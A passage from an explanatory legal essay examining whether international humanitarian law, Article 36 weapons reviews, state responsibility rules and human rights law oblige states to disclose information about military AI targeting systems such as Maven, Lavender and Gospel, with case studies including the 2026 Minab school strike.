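# Legal Scholars on Whether International Law Requires Disclosure of Military AI Systems

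## What disclosure can mean and which laws might require it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, rank them and guide weapons. They publish little about how these systems work, how they performed in testing, or how anyone established that their use would be lawful. It is unsettled whether international law obliges states to tell outsiders more. The rules of armed conflict apply to AI, but none expressly mentions it, as Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*. A duty to disclose would therefore have to follow from older rules that states wrote for other purposes.

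The question has become pressing because AI is now used in war on a large scale. According to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* (2026), US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war on Iran that began in February 2026, and AI software helped to generate and prioritise them. Supporters argue that such software makes strikes more precise and so spares civilians. Shoker and Dorsey answer that nobody outside the military can verify this. They cite the US Defense Department's claim that, in an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent. No independent body has confirmed the figure, which measures the speed of validation and not its accuracy.

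Sometimes outsiders do not even learn that a military used AI. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies image recognition to drone and satellite footage, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm; the survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) recounts that Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in a book by Katrina Manson. The number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

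### The law and the systems

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Some of it is treaty law, which binds the states that joined the treaty. The rest is customary international law, which binds states whether or not they joined a treaty, because states follow its rules in the belief that they are law. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, adds to the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, which matters because so much of the public evidence about AI targeting concerns them.

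Three principles of IHL recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and limit civilian harm. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, to affirm that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle.

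The systems fall into two broad groups. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. Sari (2026) gives the example of Phalanx, a US Navy gun system from a family of radar-guided defences in service since the early 1980s. A decision-support system helps people decide, for example by proposing or ranking targets, but leaves the final decision to them. It can be unclear how much of the decision people still make. Lavender at one stage marked 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets, and an Israeli intelligence source said that checking each one took about 20 seconds.

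### What, to whom and when

People who call for "transparency" about military AI systems may want different things. A state can confirm that a system exists, share test data, or explain the system's role in a particular attack. It can also describe its procedure for reviewing new weapons without disclosing the outcome of each review, or announce the outcome without giving the reasons.

A government can give one of these kinds of disclosure and refuse the others. After US forces killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, whom they had mistaken for an al-Qaeda target, CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, announced that its investigation had found the strike lawful. It added that many of the facts were classified. AI was not at issue in that case, but a government could easily respond the same way when it is, giving the public a legal conclusion and no way to test it.

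A strike in Iraq in February 2024 shows how hard it can be to learn what role AI played in a single attack. US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer later said that machine-learning algorithms had helped to identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes how, when reporters asked whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of it, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one the officer had described. If the second answer is accurate, both secrecy and missing records can prevent disclosure, and a duty to report AI's role in an attack would achieve little without a duty to record it.

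Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence that did not mention the circumstances of the strike. The family would want to know why he was killed and who was responsible, but those facts are mostly of no use to a rival military, which would be much more interested in the test data. A parliamentary committee or a court may be able to read classified material that neither the family nor the rival will ever see. So even a good argument that publication would endanger security does not settle whether the state owes information to its own overseers or to victims. In this debate, "disclosure" is best used to mean giving information to someone outside the military that operates the system, which excludes briefing that military's own commanders.

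What can be disclosed, and to whom, also depends on timing. Shoker and Dorsey want states to have to prove that a system can operate within the law before fielding it, instead of waiting for evidence of harm. Information at that stage is general, consisting of test results, known weaknesses and conditions of use, and there are no victims yet to receive it. After an attack, investigators need to know specifically what the system displayed, what the operator did with that information, and what else the commander knew.

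### Disclosure and explainability

A second confusion arises because governments use "transparency" in two senses, as Marijan (2025) shows in *Through a Glass, Darkly*. Some mean releasing information about how they test and evaluate their systems. Others mean that their own commanders understand a system and can step in when it goes wrong. Marijan calls this second sense internal transparency, as opposed to external transparency, which is openness towards other states and the public.

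States have mostly committed themselves to the internal kind. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 54 states had endorsed when Marijan wrote, calls for development methods, data sources and documentation that are transparent to "relevant defense personnel". It is not a binding treaty. According to Marijan, governments read transparency this narrowly because they expect AI to decide future military power and fear giving away an advantage. They also worry that detailed knowledge of a system would help an enemy poison its data or interfere with its operation. Marijan does not expect outside certification in the near term and looks instead to exchanges between governments. One model is a 2015 proposal by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, under which states would tell each other about their procedures for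 deploying weapons and the human control built into them.

Explainability, the degree to which a system's users or reviewers can understand why it produced an output, belongs on the internal side. How much of it soldiers need is disputed. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood, whom Marijan discusses, holds that a commander does not need to be able to explain a system, only to know when it will and will not work correctly. Marijan accepts this for the battlefield but argues that if an attack may have been a war crime, investigators need enough of an explanation to tell a malfunction from a human decision.

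### When opacity itself breaks the law

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that a military could violate IHL merely by using a system it does not understand. They start from the premise that many IHL rules presuppose foresight. Militaries turn to machine learning for tasks too complex to program by hand, in surroundings too disorderly to map, and even the designers often cannot follow how the resulting models work. Foresight is then hardest where the attacker most needs it. Kwik and Van Engers trace the consequences through three stages.

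Before a state fields a weapon, it must be satisfied that the weapon is not indiscriminate, which means that users can direct it at a military target and control its effects. Engineers can see why a program with hand-written rules reaches a result. If the model is opaque, they can measure its error rate, but battlefield inputs may differ from the training data, and no list of test scenarios is complete. Kwik and Van Engers concede that IHL has never required perfect accuracy and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful, but they leave open how reliable a weapon must be.

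When deploying a weapon, a commander must judge how much civilian harm to expect, which requires some idea of how the weapon will behave in that place against that enemy. Nobody can audit a neural network in the middle of an operation. Kwik and Van Engers think it would probably be enough to know how changes in the inputs affect the weapon's behaviour, provided that developers pass on the weaknesses they found. Failing to pass these on can be lethal. During the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and a later inquiry blamed the error partly on poor attention to weaknesses at the design stage, which left the operators unaware of them.

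After harm occurs, states must prevent repetition and prosecute the gravest violations, and both require finding out what went wrong. Criminal law also generally requires that the accused knew what would happen, or at least accepted the risk. Kwik and Van Engers give an example from finance, in which a US court convicted a trader, Michael Coscia, of manipulating markets with an algorithm. The court relied on testimony that Coscia had asked for a program that would do this. If the program had been told only to maximise profit and had learned to manipulate markets by itself, prosecutors might have been unable to prove intent, and opacity would have protected the people who chose to rely on it.

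Their conclusion is more cautious than their argument might suggest. They write that IHL does not explicitly ban opaque AI, but "an argument could be made" that a state cannot use a fully opaque weapon and still meet all its obligations. They focus mainly on physical weapons and leave out purely digital decision support, the subject of much of the current controversy.

Other work covers part of that gap. Sari and Evans analyse a fictional decision-support system that recommends a strike based on flawed data about civilians. In their view, a commander who attacks on its advice without good grounds for trusting it has done no better than flip a coin and has failed in the duty to verify the target. The commander need not have tested the system personally and may rely on the work of those who developed, tested and reviewed it. Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, argues in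 the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that the legality of an attack often depends on the explanation a commander can give for it. A commander who does not know why the software nominated a target can explain little. Proportionality is the hardest case, because the value of a military advantage changes as the war progresses. Sullivan quotes Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of it are possible.

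The law does not require as much explanation as possible, either. The Asser Institute (2024), summarizing later work by Kwik and Van Engers, notes that simpler models are easier to explain but tend to predict less well, and that a less reliable weapon makes more mistakes. *Performance or Explainability?* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2023) concludes that IHL sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that performance should come first above that minimum.

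### Why a duty to understand is not a duty to tell

All of these obligations fall on the people who build, review and use the system, and those people can meet them in secret. A military could field a fully explainable targeting system, train every operator in its weaknesses, and publish nothing. It could also publish the entire code of a neural network that no one can interpret. Secrecy and lack of explainability are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. Ashley Deeks, an American legal scholar, calls the combination of secret government activity and AI that is hard to understand a "double black box".

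Sullivan distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the mismatch between how neural networks compute and how people reason. His legal argument concerns the third. He does not object to concealment, and writes that information on how military targeting systems work will "undoubtedly and appropriately remain classified".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote IHL, makes a similar distinction in practice. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025 describes autonomous weapons as indiscriminate by nature if their users cannot understand, predict or explain the output. The submission's 16 recommendations on decision-support systems call for developers to design for transparency, record the limits of their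 testing and make that record available to users, but none calls for a state to publish anything.

A serious objection is that a duty nobody outside can check is easy to neglect. Shoker and Dorsey want states to demonstrate compliance in a way that others can verify, but they argue that the law needs this to stay relevant, and do not point to an existing rule that requires it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) likewise recommends that states provide "immediate transparency" about AI's role in the use of force. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision, goes further and proposes additional rules that would require such transparency. Campaigners may ask for new rules to remove doubt about an existing duty, so these proposals do not prove that current law contains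 no such duty. They do suggest that campaigners cannot easily cite a general duty to inform the public.

The need to understand a military AI system comes closest to a need to disclose information about it after an attack, because a prosecution requires evidence of what the system did and at least some of that evidence has to reach a court. Even then, the evidence goes to a judge, who may hear it in secret.

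### The candidate legal sources

If a duty to disclose exists, it has to come from somewhere else in the law. The main candidates are:

- Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, under which a state must check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law.
- Common Article 1, the provision in all four Geneva Conventions by which states undertake to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them.
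- The duties to investigate suspected violations and to repair the harm they cause. The general rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, also cover wrongful acts that involve AI, as Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes.
- The human right to life under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee interpreted it in its General Comment No. 36 of 2018, which the legal journal *JUSTICE* cites alongside literature on weapons reviews.

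## Weapons reviews under Article 36 and why they stay secret

Article 36 is one of the few rules of IHL that apply in peacetime, while a state is still deciding whether to build or buy a system. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review any new system they study, develop, acquire or adopt, and ask whether its use would be illegal in some or all situations. The drafters left the key terms undefined, and states and scholars disagree about what they mean. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, works through the provision step by step and applies it to AI.

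### How a review works

The duty to review a weapon begins at the "study" stage, which covers research that a state does itself and research that it pays companies or universities to do. Buchan cites a 2020 blog post by Marcos Kotlik for this reading. A review at that stage can be light, but it should become more intensive once development starts. A state that buys a finished system must also review it, and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another state's finding. A material change to a system already in service makes it "new" again. For example, a state must conduct another review if engineers modify software that guards a military's own networks so that it can pursue attackers into their networks, but not if they make a drone lighter to save fuel. A new review is also due when the state's legal obligations change, such as when it joins a treaty that affects the weapon.

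Article 36 does not specify who must conduct a weapons review. Some states have standing committees, and others rely on a single official. Buchan thinks that even a commander in the field could conduct a review with a legal adviser's help, but doubts that this would work for complex AI, because the commander may have no engineers to consult.

The reviewers check the system's normal or expected use against all the international law that binds their state, including human rights and environmental law. They look first for a rule that specifically bans or restricts this kind of weapon. If they find none, they apply general rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons. It is disputed whether a weapon must also satisfy "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", which the Protocol invokes for cases that no treaty covers. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New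 Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006) advises reviewers to consider them. Buchan argues that states use these phrases only to interpret other rules. The dispute matters for weapons that select human targets by themselves, because a reviewer could use these principles to reject a weapon that breaks no specific rule.

The reviewers can find the system lawful, unlawful, or lawful under certain conditions. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist of conditions for its use. The ICRC holds that if the reviewers find that international law prohibits a weapon, the state should halt its development or purchase as a matter of law. Sari and Evans read Article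 36 more narrowly, as concerning only use. In their view, it does not itself forbid a state to develop or possess a weapon that it could never lawfully use.

### What AI makes harder

Reviewers depend on tests, so they face the limits of testing opaque models that Kwik and Van Engers describe. A neural network may reliably distinguish combatants from civilians in tests, but if nobody can explain why, Buchan writes, its good record may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy may also learn to fool the system, for example by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Buchan does not rule out such systems, but engineers have to satisfy the reviewers that each system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the engineers cannot, the reviewers may limit the system to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, and reject it if those limits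 prove inadequate.

AI systems also keep changing after the review. Suppliers retrain and update them, and the international lawyers Goussac and Liivoja point out in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) that it is unclear when an update makes a system new enough to need another review. Under Buchan's test of material change, states would not have to review systems continuously. Australia is stricter about autonomous weapons, and its 2024 guide extends reviews from a weapon's inception into its time in service. Assaad and Dorsey add in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) that a system's purpose can change. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, but its operators experimented with it until it became a tool for targeting, which an approval for video analysis would not cover.

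Much of the evidence that reviewers need belongs to companies. Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and a shortage of technical expertise among the obstacles to obtaining it. Sellers' claims are a poor substitute. In *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003), McClelland, a British Army lawyer who reviewed weapons, warned that sellers may make "impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality". Sari and Evans observe that companies in the UK increasingly develop systems with private money, and that the official review may begin only when the Ministry of Defence considers buying one. A government also cannot disclose test data that its supplier never handed over.

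### Is there a duty to publish?

Article 36 does not require a state to publish a review or show it to anyone. During the drafting, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea did not win wide support, as Goussac and Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The drafters left the task to each state. A blog post published by the ICRC (2019) cites the drafting record for the view that a state's finding does not bind other states. On that view, the provision expresses little more than an expectation that states will examine a weapon's legality carefully before adopting it. Other governments can still call the weapon unlawful, but they have no evident right to read the review.

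The ICRC's 1987 Commentary on Additional Protocol I comes closest to supporting a duty to disclose weapons reviews. Paragraph 1470 infers from Article 36 that states must establish internal procedures for settling questions of legality, and adds that other parties "can ask to be informed on this point". "This point" could mean the procedures or the legality of a particular weapon. The ICRC took the first reading in its 2006 guide, which says that a state need not publish its findings or share them with other states. But the guide says a state must share its review procedures with other parties under Article 84, which requires parties to send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the Protocol.

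Even this limited duty is open to challenge. States owe it only to other parties, so neither the public nor victims can invoke it. A government could also argue that an internal order of its defence ministry is neither a law nor a regulation. The ICRC found that five of the six states that had released their procedures by 2006 had established them through ministry instructions, directives or orders. Some states may have no procedure to share. The ICRC thinks Article 36 requires a formal, standing procedure, whereas Buchan thinks a state can comply by arranging each review ad hoc.

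The ICRC guide leaves each state to decide who may see its records, but lists considerations that favour openness. One is the duty to ensure respect for IHL, especially if the reviewers have found that using the weapon would break the law. Secrecy is hardest to defend in that case, because other armies may be using the same weapon. But the ICRC presents this as a factor for the state to consider, and does not call disclosure an obligation.

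### What states reveal and what they withhold

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. Buchan cites an estimate from *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist, that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The figure is hard to interpret because a state missing from the count may be ignoring its duty or conducting reviews in secret. Buchan thinks many parties probably do not comply.

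Some governments describe their procedures. SIPRI (2017), the Stockholm peace research institute, sent states a questionnaire and published accounts of how nine of them conduct reviews, partly to build confidence between states. Australia has since published its own guide, which explains that reviewers may find a weapon generally lawful and attach "employment considerations" for commanders.

The UK has also published an account of its review process, but Sari and Evans find remarkably little official guidance on what the law of armed conflict requires of military AI. The Ministry of Defence's directive on AI devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law, and advises companies to obtain their own legal advice. *Written evidence from Professor Aurel Sari*, submitted to a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026, objects that only the government can determine what the UK's obligations require.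 The ministry is revising its manual on the law of armed conflict, and Sari expects the new edition to address AI.

Buchan accepts that states have legitimate security reasons for keeping reviews confidential. These reasons are clearest for test results, since an enemy who learns that a vehicle's sensors fail in bad weather can wait for rain. The conditions attached to an approval may reveal the same weakness. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold the membership of a review committee or the legal standards it applies, because knowing them would not help anyone evade a weapon.

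Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling a careful review from a careless one. According to Buchan, it can cause reviews to vary in intensity and raise doubts about whether states conduct them rigorously, or at all. Those doubts are greatest for AI that can attack targets autonomously.

Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state should explain how it conducts weapons reviews, at what points in a system's life and against which standards, but may keep the results and technical detail secret. No international regime verifies military AI as existing regimes verify nuclear and chemical weapons, so national reviews are the main way for states to show that their systems can be used lawfully. Goussac and Liivoja recommend this disclosure as a way to build confidence, and do not claim that the law already requires it.

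Governments could accept publishing their review procedures fairly easily, partly because it would reveal so little. Outsiders could learn from a published procedure that a state's reviewers never consult engineers, but not whether the reviewers followed the procedure for a particular system or whether the ministry heeded their advice. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) suggested going further by considering whether to publish certain results and by giving independent bodies a role in enforcing compliance.

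### States outside the Protocol

The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, so Article 84 does not entitle anyone to information from them. Any duty they have to review weapons would have to come from customary law or another treaty.

Assaad and Dorsey think that Article 36 arguably reflects customary law. International courts have sometimes treated very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of a parallel customary rule, and Buchan notes that the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 already contained a duty to review weapons. The ICRC reasons that a state forbidden to use illegal weapons must check whether its new weapons are legal.

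However, there is little evidence of the consistent practice and sense of legal duty that custom requires. Most parties to the Protocol have no known review procedure. The conduct of non-parties carries particular weight because they are not simply following the treaty, but only two, the United States and Israel, are known to conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel called reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but added that Article 36 does not bind it. The same lack of evidence weakens the narrower claim that custom requires a review only before a weapon enters service.

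Common Article 1 is a firmer basis, because both countries are parties to the Geneva Conventions. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state that fields an AI system without assessing whether it can be used lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review before fielding, but quotes the legal scholar Natalia Jevglevskaja, who calls it "fallacious" to treat this duty as identical to the one in Article 36. The Common Article 1 duty covers only IHL and does not require reviews during study and development. But Goussac and Liivoja point out that it also applies beyond weapons, means and methods of warfare, and after deployment, so it suits software that falls outside those categories or changes while in use.

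Common Article 1 does not mention publication either. It might still give other governments a reason to ask for information, depending on how far the duty to "ensure respect" extends. Sari and Evans explain that the International Court of Justice has endorsed the view that states must also act against violations by other states, while the UK accepts a duty only towards people and entities within its own jurisdiction. On the Court's view, a government that arms an ally could say it needs to know how the ally reviews its weapons, but this would not oblige the ally to answer.

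### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's targeting software in Gaza shows how these uncertainties combine. Lavender uses many sources of data to mark people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as targets. Buchan writes that human analysts check the output of both systems and senior intelligence officers make the final choice of targets. Israel often uses Lavender with another system, Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes.

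Article 36 does not bind Israel as a treaty rule, and the case that it binds Israel as customary law is weak. Common Article 1 does bind Israel, and the arguments of Buchan and of Goussac and Liivoja imply that it required an assessment of these systems before the military began using them.

If Article 36 did apply, the systems would still have to count as means of warfare. The usual definition comes from McClelland, who included equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force, such as a mine-clearing vehicle. Buchan concludes that Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? qualify because they help operators to identify targets, but that software for navigation or mapping terrain would not. Sari, however, stated in evidence to Parliament that decision-support systems are not weapons, means or methods of warfare. Buchan's view is more persuasive for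 software that nominates targets, because a list of people to strike contributes to an attack at least as directly as a cleared path through a minefield.

The classification also matters for the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Targeting software could therefore go unreviewed unless it is an integral part of a weapon system.

A published review of Lavender might show what error rate the reviewers had accepted, because under the ICRC's guide they should examine the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, along with a technical description and the intended types of target. For Where's Daddy?, the conditions of approval would reveal more. Buchan argues that because the system directs attacks to homes, a review would have to warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm. It would also have to require a careful estimate of that harm before each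 strike, and prompt commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition. Publication would show whether Israel's reviewers had imposed any such conditions, and outsiders could compare them with the reported 20 seconds spent checking each of Lavender's targets.

A published Article 36 review would not show how a military used the system in practice. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass such a review. They see the main problem in how the Israeli military used these systems to generate many targets very quickly. Reviewers assess normal or expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse. A government that published only a favourable review could therefore make a system look lawful while its forces were using it unlawfully. Outsiders would need information about particular attacks to detect this.

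### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States may yet agree on a clearer rule. A group of governmental experts has been discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and Buchan notes that states are considering whether a new treaty should govern them.

The proposals so far suggest that any provision on reviews would deal with procedure. According to Buchan, France recommended in 2020 that states exchange information on their national review procedures and jointly define best practices. Two years later, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the United States proposed a set of good practices. Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common practices on legal reviews, auditing and reporting for military AI more broadly. Governments that already describe their procedures would lose little by accepting a duty to exchange such information.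 A duty to release results would face the security objections that have kept reviews confidential. Rules limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Gospel or Lavender, because people make the final decision to attack.

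## State accountability after an attack

A weapons review covers how forces might use a system. Once an attack has harmed civilians, other rules apply to what the forces did and what their state owes as a result. Victims and other governments can use some of these rules to demand information, but it is less certain that the state has to provide it.

### How a state becomes responsible

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then make full reparation, which can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement of the breach or an apology. States have not turned the articles into a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law.

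The use of AI makes it only slightly harder to attribute an attack to a state. Armed forces are organs of the state, which is responsible for what they do even when they exceed their orders. This remains true when a military acts on a software recommendation, so its government cannot attribute the conduct to the program instead. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023), by Berenice Boutin, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute, also examines what happens before an attack. A state may be responsible if, when developing or buying a system, it fails to ensure that the system complies with international law. It may also be responsible in connection with the conduct of other states or private companies. Proving such claims would require test reports and contracts as well as the record of a particular strike.

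Proving a breach is harder. To judge whether attackers did everything feasible to verify a target, a claimant has to know how much time they had and which checks they skipped. Wreckage and satellite images can show what a missile hit, and often who fired it, but the information about time and checks is in the attackers' own files.

International courts have only weak means of obtaining a state's military records. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after mines damaged British warships off Albania, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely on inferences because Albania's exclusive control of its waters made direct proof hard to obtain. But Britain refused to hand over certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. A claimant today could likewise build a case from circumstantial evidence, but the attacking state might withhold its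 operational records with little consequence.

### Harm that breaks no rule

Even full access to the facts would leave many victims without a claim. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argues in *AI and the Actual IHL Accountability Gap* (2022) that people who blame new technology for accountability gaps overlook an older one. An attack that kills civilians can still be proportionate, and an accident may break no rule. In such cases the state owes no reparation and nobody has committed a war crime. AI can create more such cases by introducing new sources of error.

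Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) proposes that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not they acted lawfully. This would be new law, and it would make secrecy less of an obstacle for families seeking compensation, because they would have to prove that a state's attack caused the harm but not what its officers knew at the time. Under existing law, a family that receives nothing may be unable to find out whether the attack was lawful or the state is hiding a violation.

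### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of the gravest violations and bring them to trial. Rule 158 of the ICRC's study of customary law sets out a broader duty to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by a state's nationals or armed forces and, if appropriate, to prosecute the suspects. Orenstein (2026), in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, bases the duty to investigate on this rule and on Common Article 1, and argues that a credible allegation is enough to trigger it. He adds that the US military's manual and instructions also require such investigations.

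None of these rules requires the state to publish its findings. The ICRC and the Geneva Academy's *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2019) treat transparency as part of an effective investigation, along with independence, impartiality, thoroughness and promptness, but accept that security may limit what a state releases. They also cover non-criminal violations that an administrative inquiry can handle. Their subtitle, "Law, Policy, and Good Practice", indicates that not every recommendation is a legal duty.

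Orenstein goes further, concluding that a "publicly disclosed investigation is not optional" and that the law requires it. The authorities he cites support the duty to investigate, but he cites none for the duty to publish.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". A military that never assesses the effects of AI-assisted strikes cannot know whether its tools help. But it can do so in secret, so the practical purposes of an investigation also do not settle whether international law requires disclosure.

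### The human rights case for disclosure

Human rights law contains the most direct support for disclosure. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily, and the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors compliance. In paragraph 64 of General Comment No. 36, the Committee writes that states "should, in general, disclose the criteria for attacking with lethal force" people or objects when they expect the attack to kill. The disclosure should include the legal basis for specific attacks, how the state identifies military targets, the circumstances in which it used the relevant means and methods of warfare, and whether it considered less harmful alternatives.

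The paragraph does not mention AI, but software that nominates or ranks targets is part of how they are identified, so an honest account of that process would have to include it. A state could give such an account without releasing code or test data.

The Committee's "should" is weaker than the "must" it uses in the next sentence for the duty to investigate suspected violations. "In general" allows exceptions, which the paragraph does not specify. A state could cite military secrecy and still claim to be following the Committee's guidance, although a state that never disclosed anything could hardly make that claim.

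On investigations, paragraph 64 refers to paragraphs 27 and 28, where the Committee demands more. Investigations must be transparent, and states should publish their findings, conclusions and recommendations, subject only to "absolutely necessary redactions". States should also give relevant details to the victims' next of kin. This is much closer to a duty to publish than anything in IHL.

Philip Alston made an earlier and bolder version of the argument in his *Study on Targeted Killings* (2010), written as UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. The study examined how states selected individuals in advance and killed them, often with drones, under unpublished rules. Alston argued that human rights law and international humanitarian law both require transparency, and that without disclosure states have "a virtual and impermissible license to kill". He wanted states to publish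 their legal basis for the killings, their reasons for killing instead of capturing, their safeguards and the number of civilians killed.

Alston's reasoning also applies to AI because he objected to hidden procedures for choosing targets, whatever the technology. The Committee has since supported his claim about human rights law, though in softer language. His claim about IHL is harder to defend because IHL treaties contain no general duty to publish targeting criteria.

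### How governments can reply

General comments and special rapporteurs' reports are not treaties, so a government can correctly answer that neither text binds it. But the Committee is interpreting a treaty that does bind its parties, and the International Court of Justice said in the Diallo case (2010) that it should give the Committee's interpretations "great weight". The government's answer is stronger against paragraph 64 than against other parts of the general comment, because paragraph 64 says "should, in general", and giving that wording great weight does not make it a strict obligation.

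The United States objects more broadly that the Covenant does not apply to its actions abroad. Under Article 2, each party owes the Covenant's rights to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", which the United States reads as two conditions that must both be met. The International Court of Justice rejected that reading in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. However, that opinion concerned an occupier, which has control on the ground, unlike a state firing missiles from the sea. The Committee covers such strikes by extending the duty to people whose lives a state's military activities affect directly and foreseeably.

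Courts have not settled this point. The European Court of Human Rights, applying a different treaty, held in 2021 that the active fighting between Russia and Georgia in 2008 largely fell outside Russia's jurisdiction. In 2025 it took a broader view of jurisdiction when it ruled on Russia's attacks in Ukraine. The US position on missile strikes is therefore contested, though the 2021 ruling gives it some support.

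A government can also argue that IHL, as the more specialised law, displaces human rights law in war. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that IHL determines which killings in combat are arbitrary. On that view, a strike that complies with IHL will normally respect the right to life too, but this does not mean that the state may keep its reasons secret. IHL neither requires nor forbids states to publish targeting criteria, so a state could publish them and comply with both bodies of law. A government would have to show that states left publication out of IHL to protect secrecy, not merely that they never addressed it.

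### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths and later revised this to 156. Airwars counts at least two missiles, Orenstein three.

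The evidence strongly indicates that the United States carried out the attack. Fragments and video indicate that the weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no other party to the war is known to use. In March, two US officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that a military inquiry had preliminarily found that US forces were responsible.

The cause of the error is also fairly clear. The building once belonged to an adjacent naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off and became a school, a change visible in commercial satellite images. According to Orenstein, the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as military, and CENTCOM officers reportedly created the target coordinates from this listing without checking whether it was current. He finds this hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify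 a target.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had breached that duty. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the mission also classed the strike as the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) adds that the mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. The officers could still have aimed at the school in the belief that it was a military building.

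Orenstein had concluded in March, six months before the mission reported, that a war crimes prosecution was unlikely because nobody in the chain of command appeared to have known that the building was a school. He was considering a different offence, intentionally attacking civilian objects. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The disagreement is about individual guilt, but a state can be responsible for failing to take precautions even if nobody committed a crime.

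### What AI did

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform powered by the company Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign.

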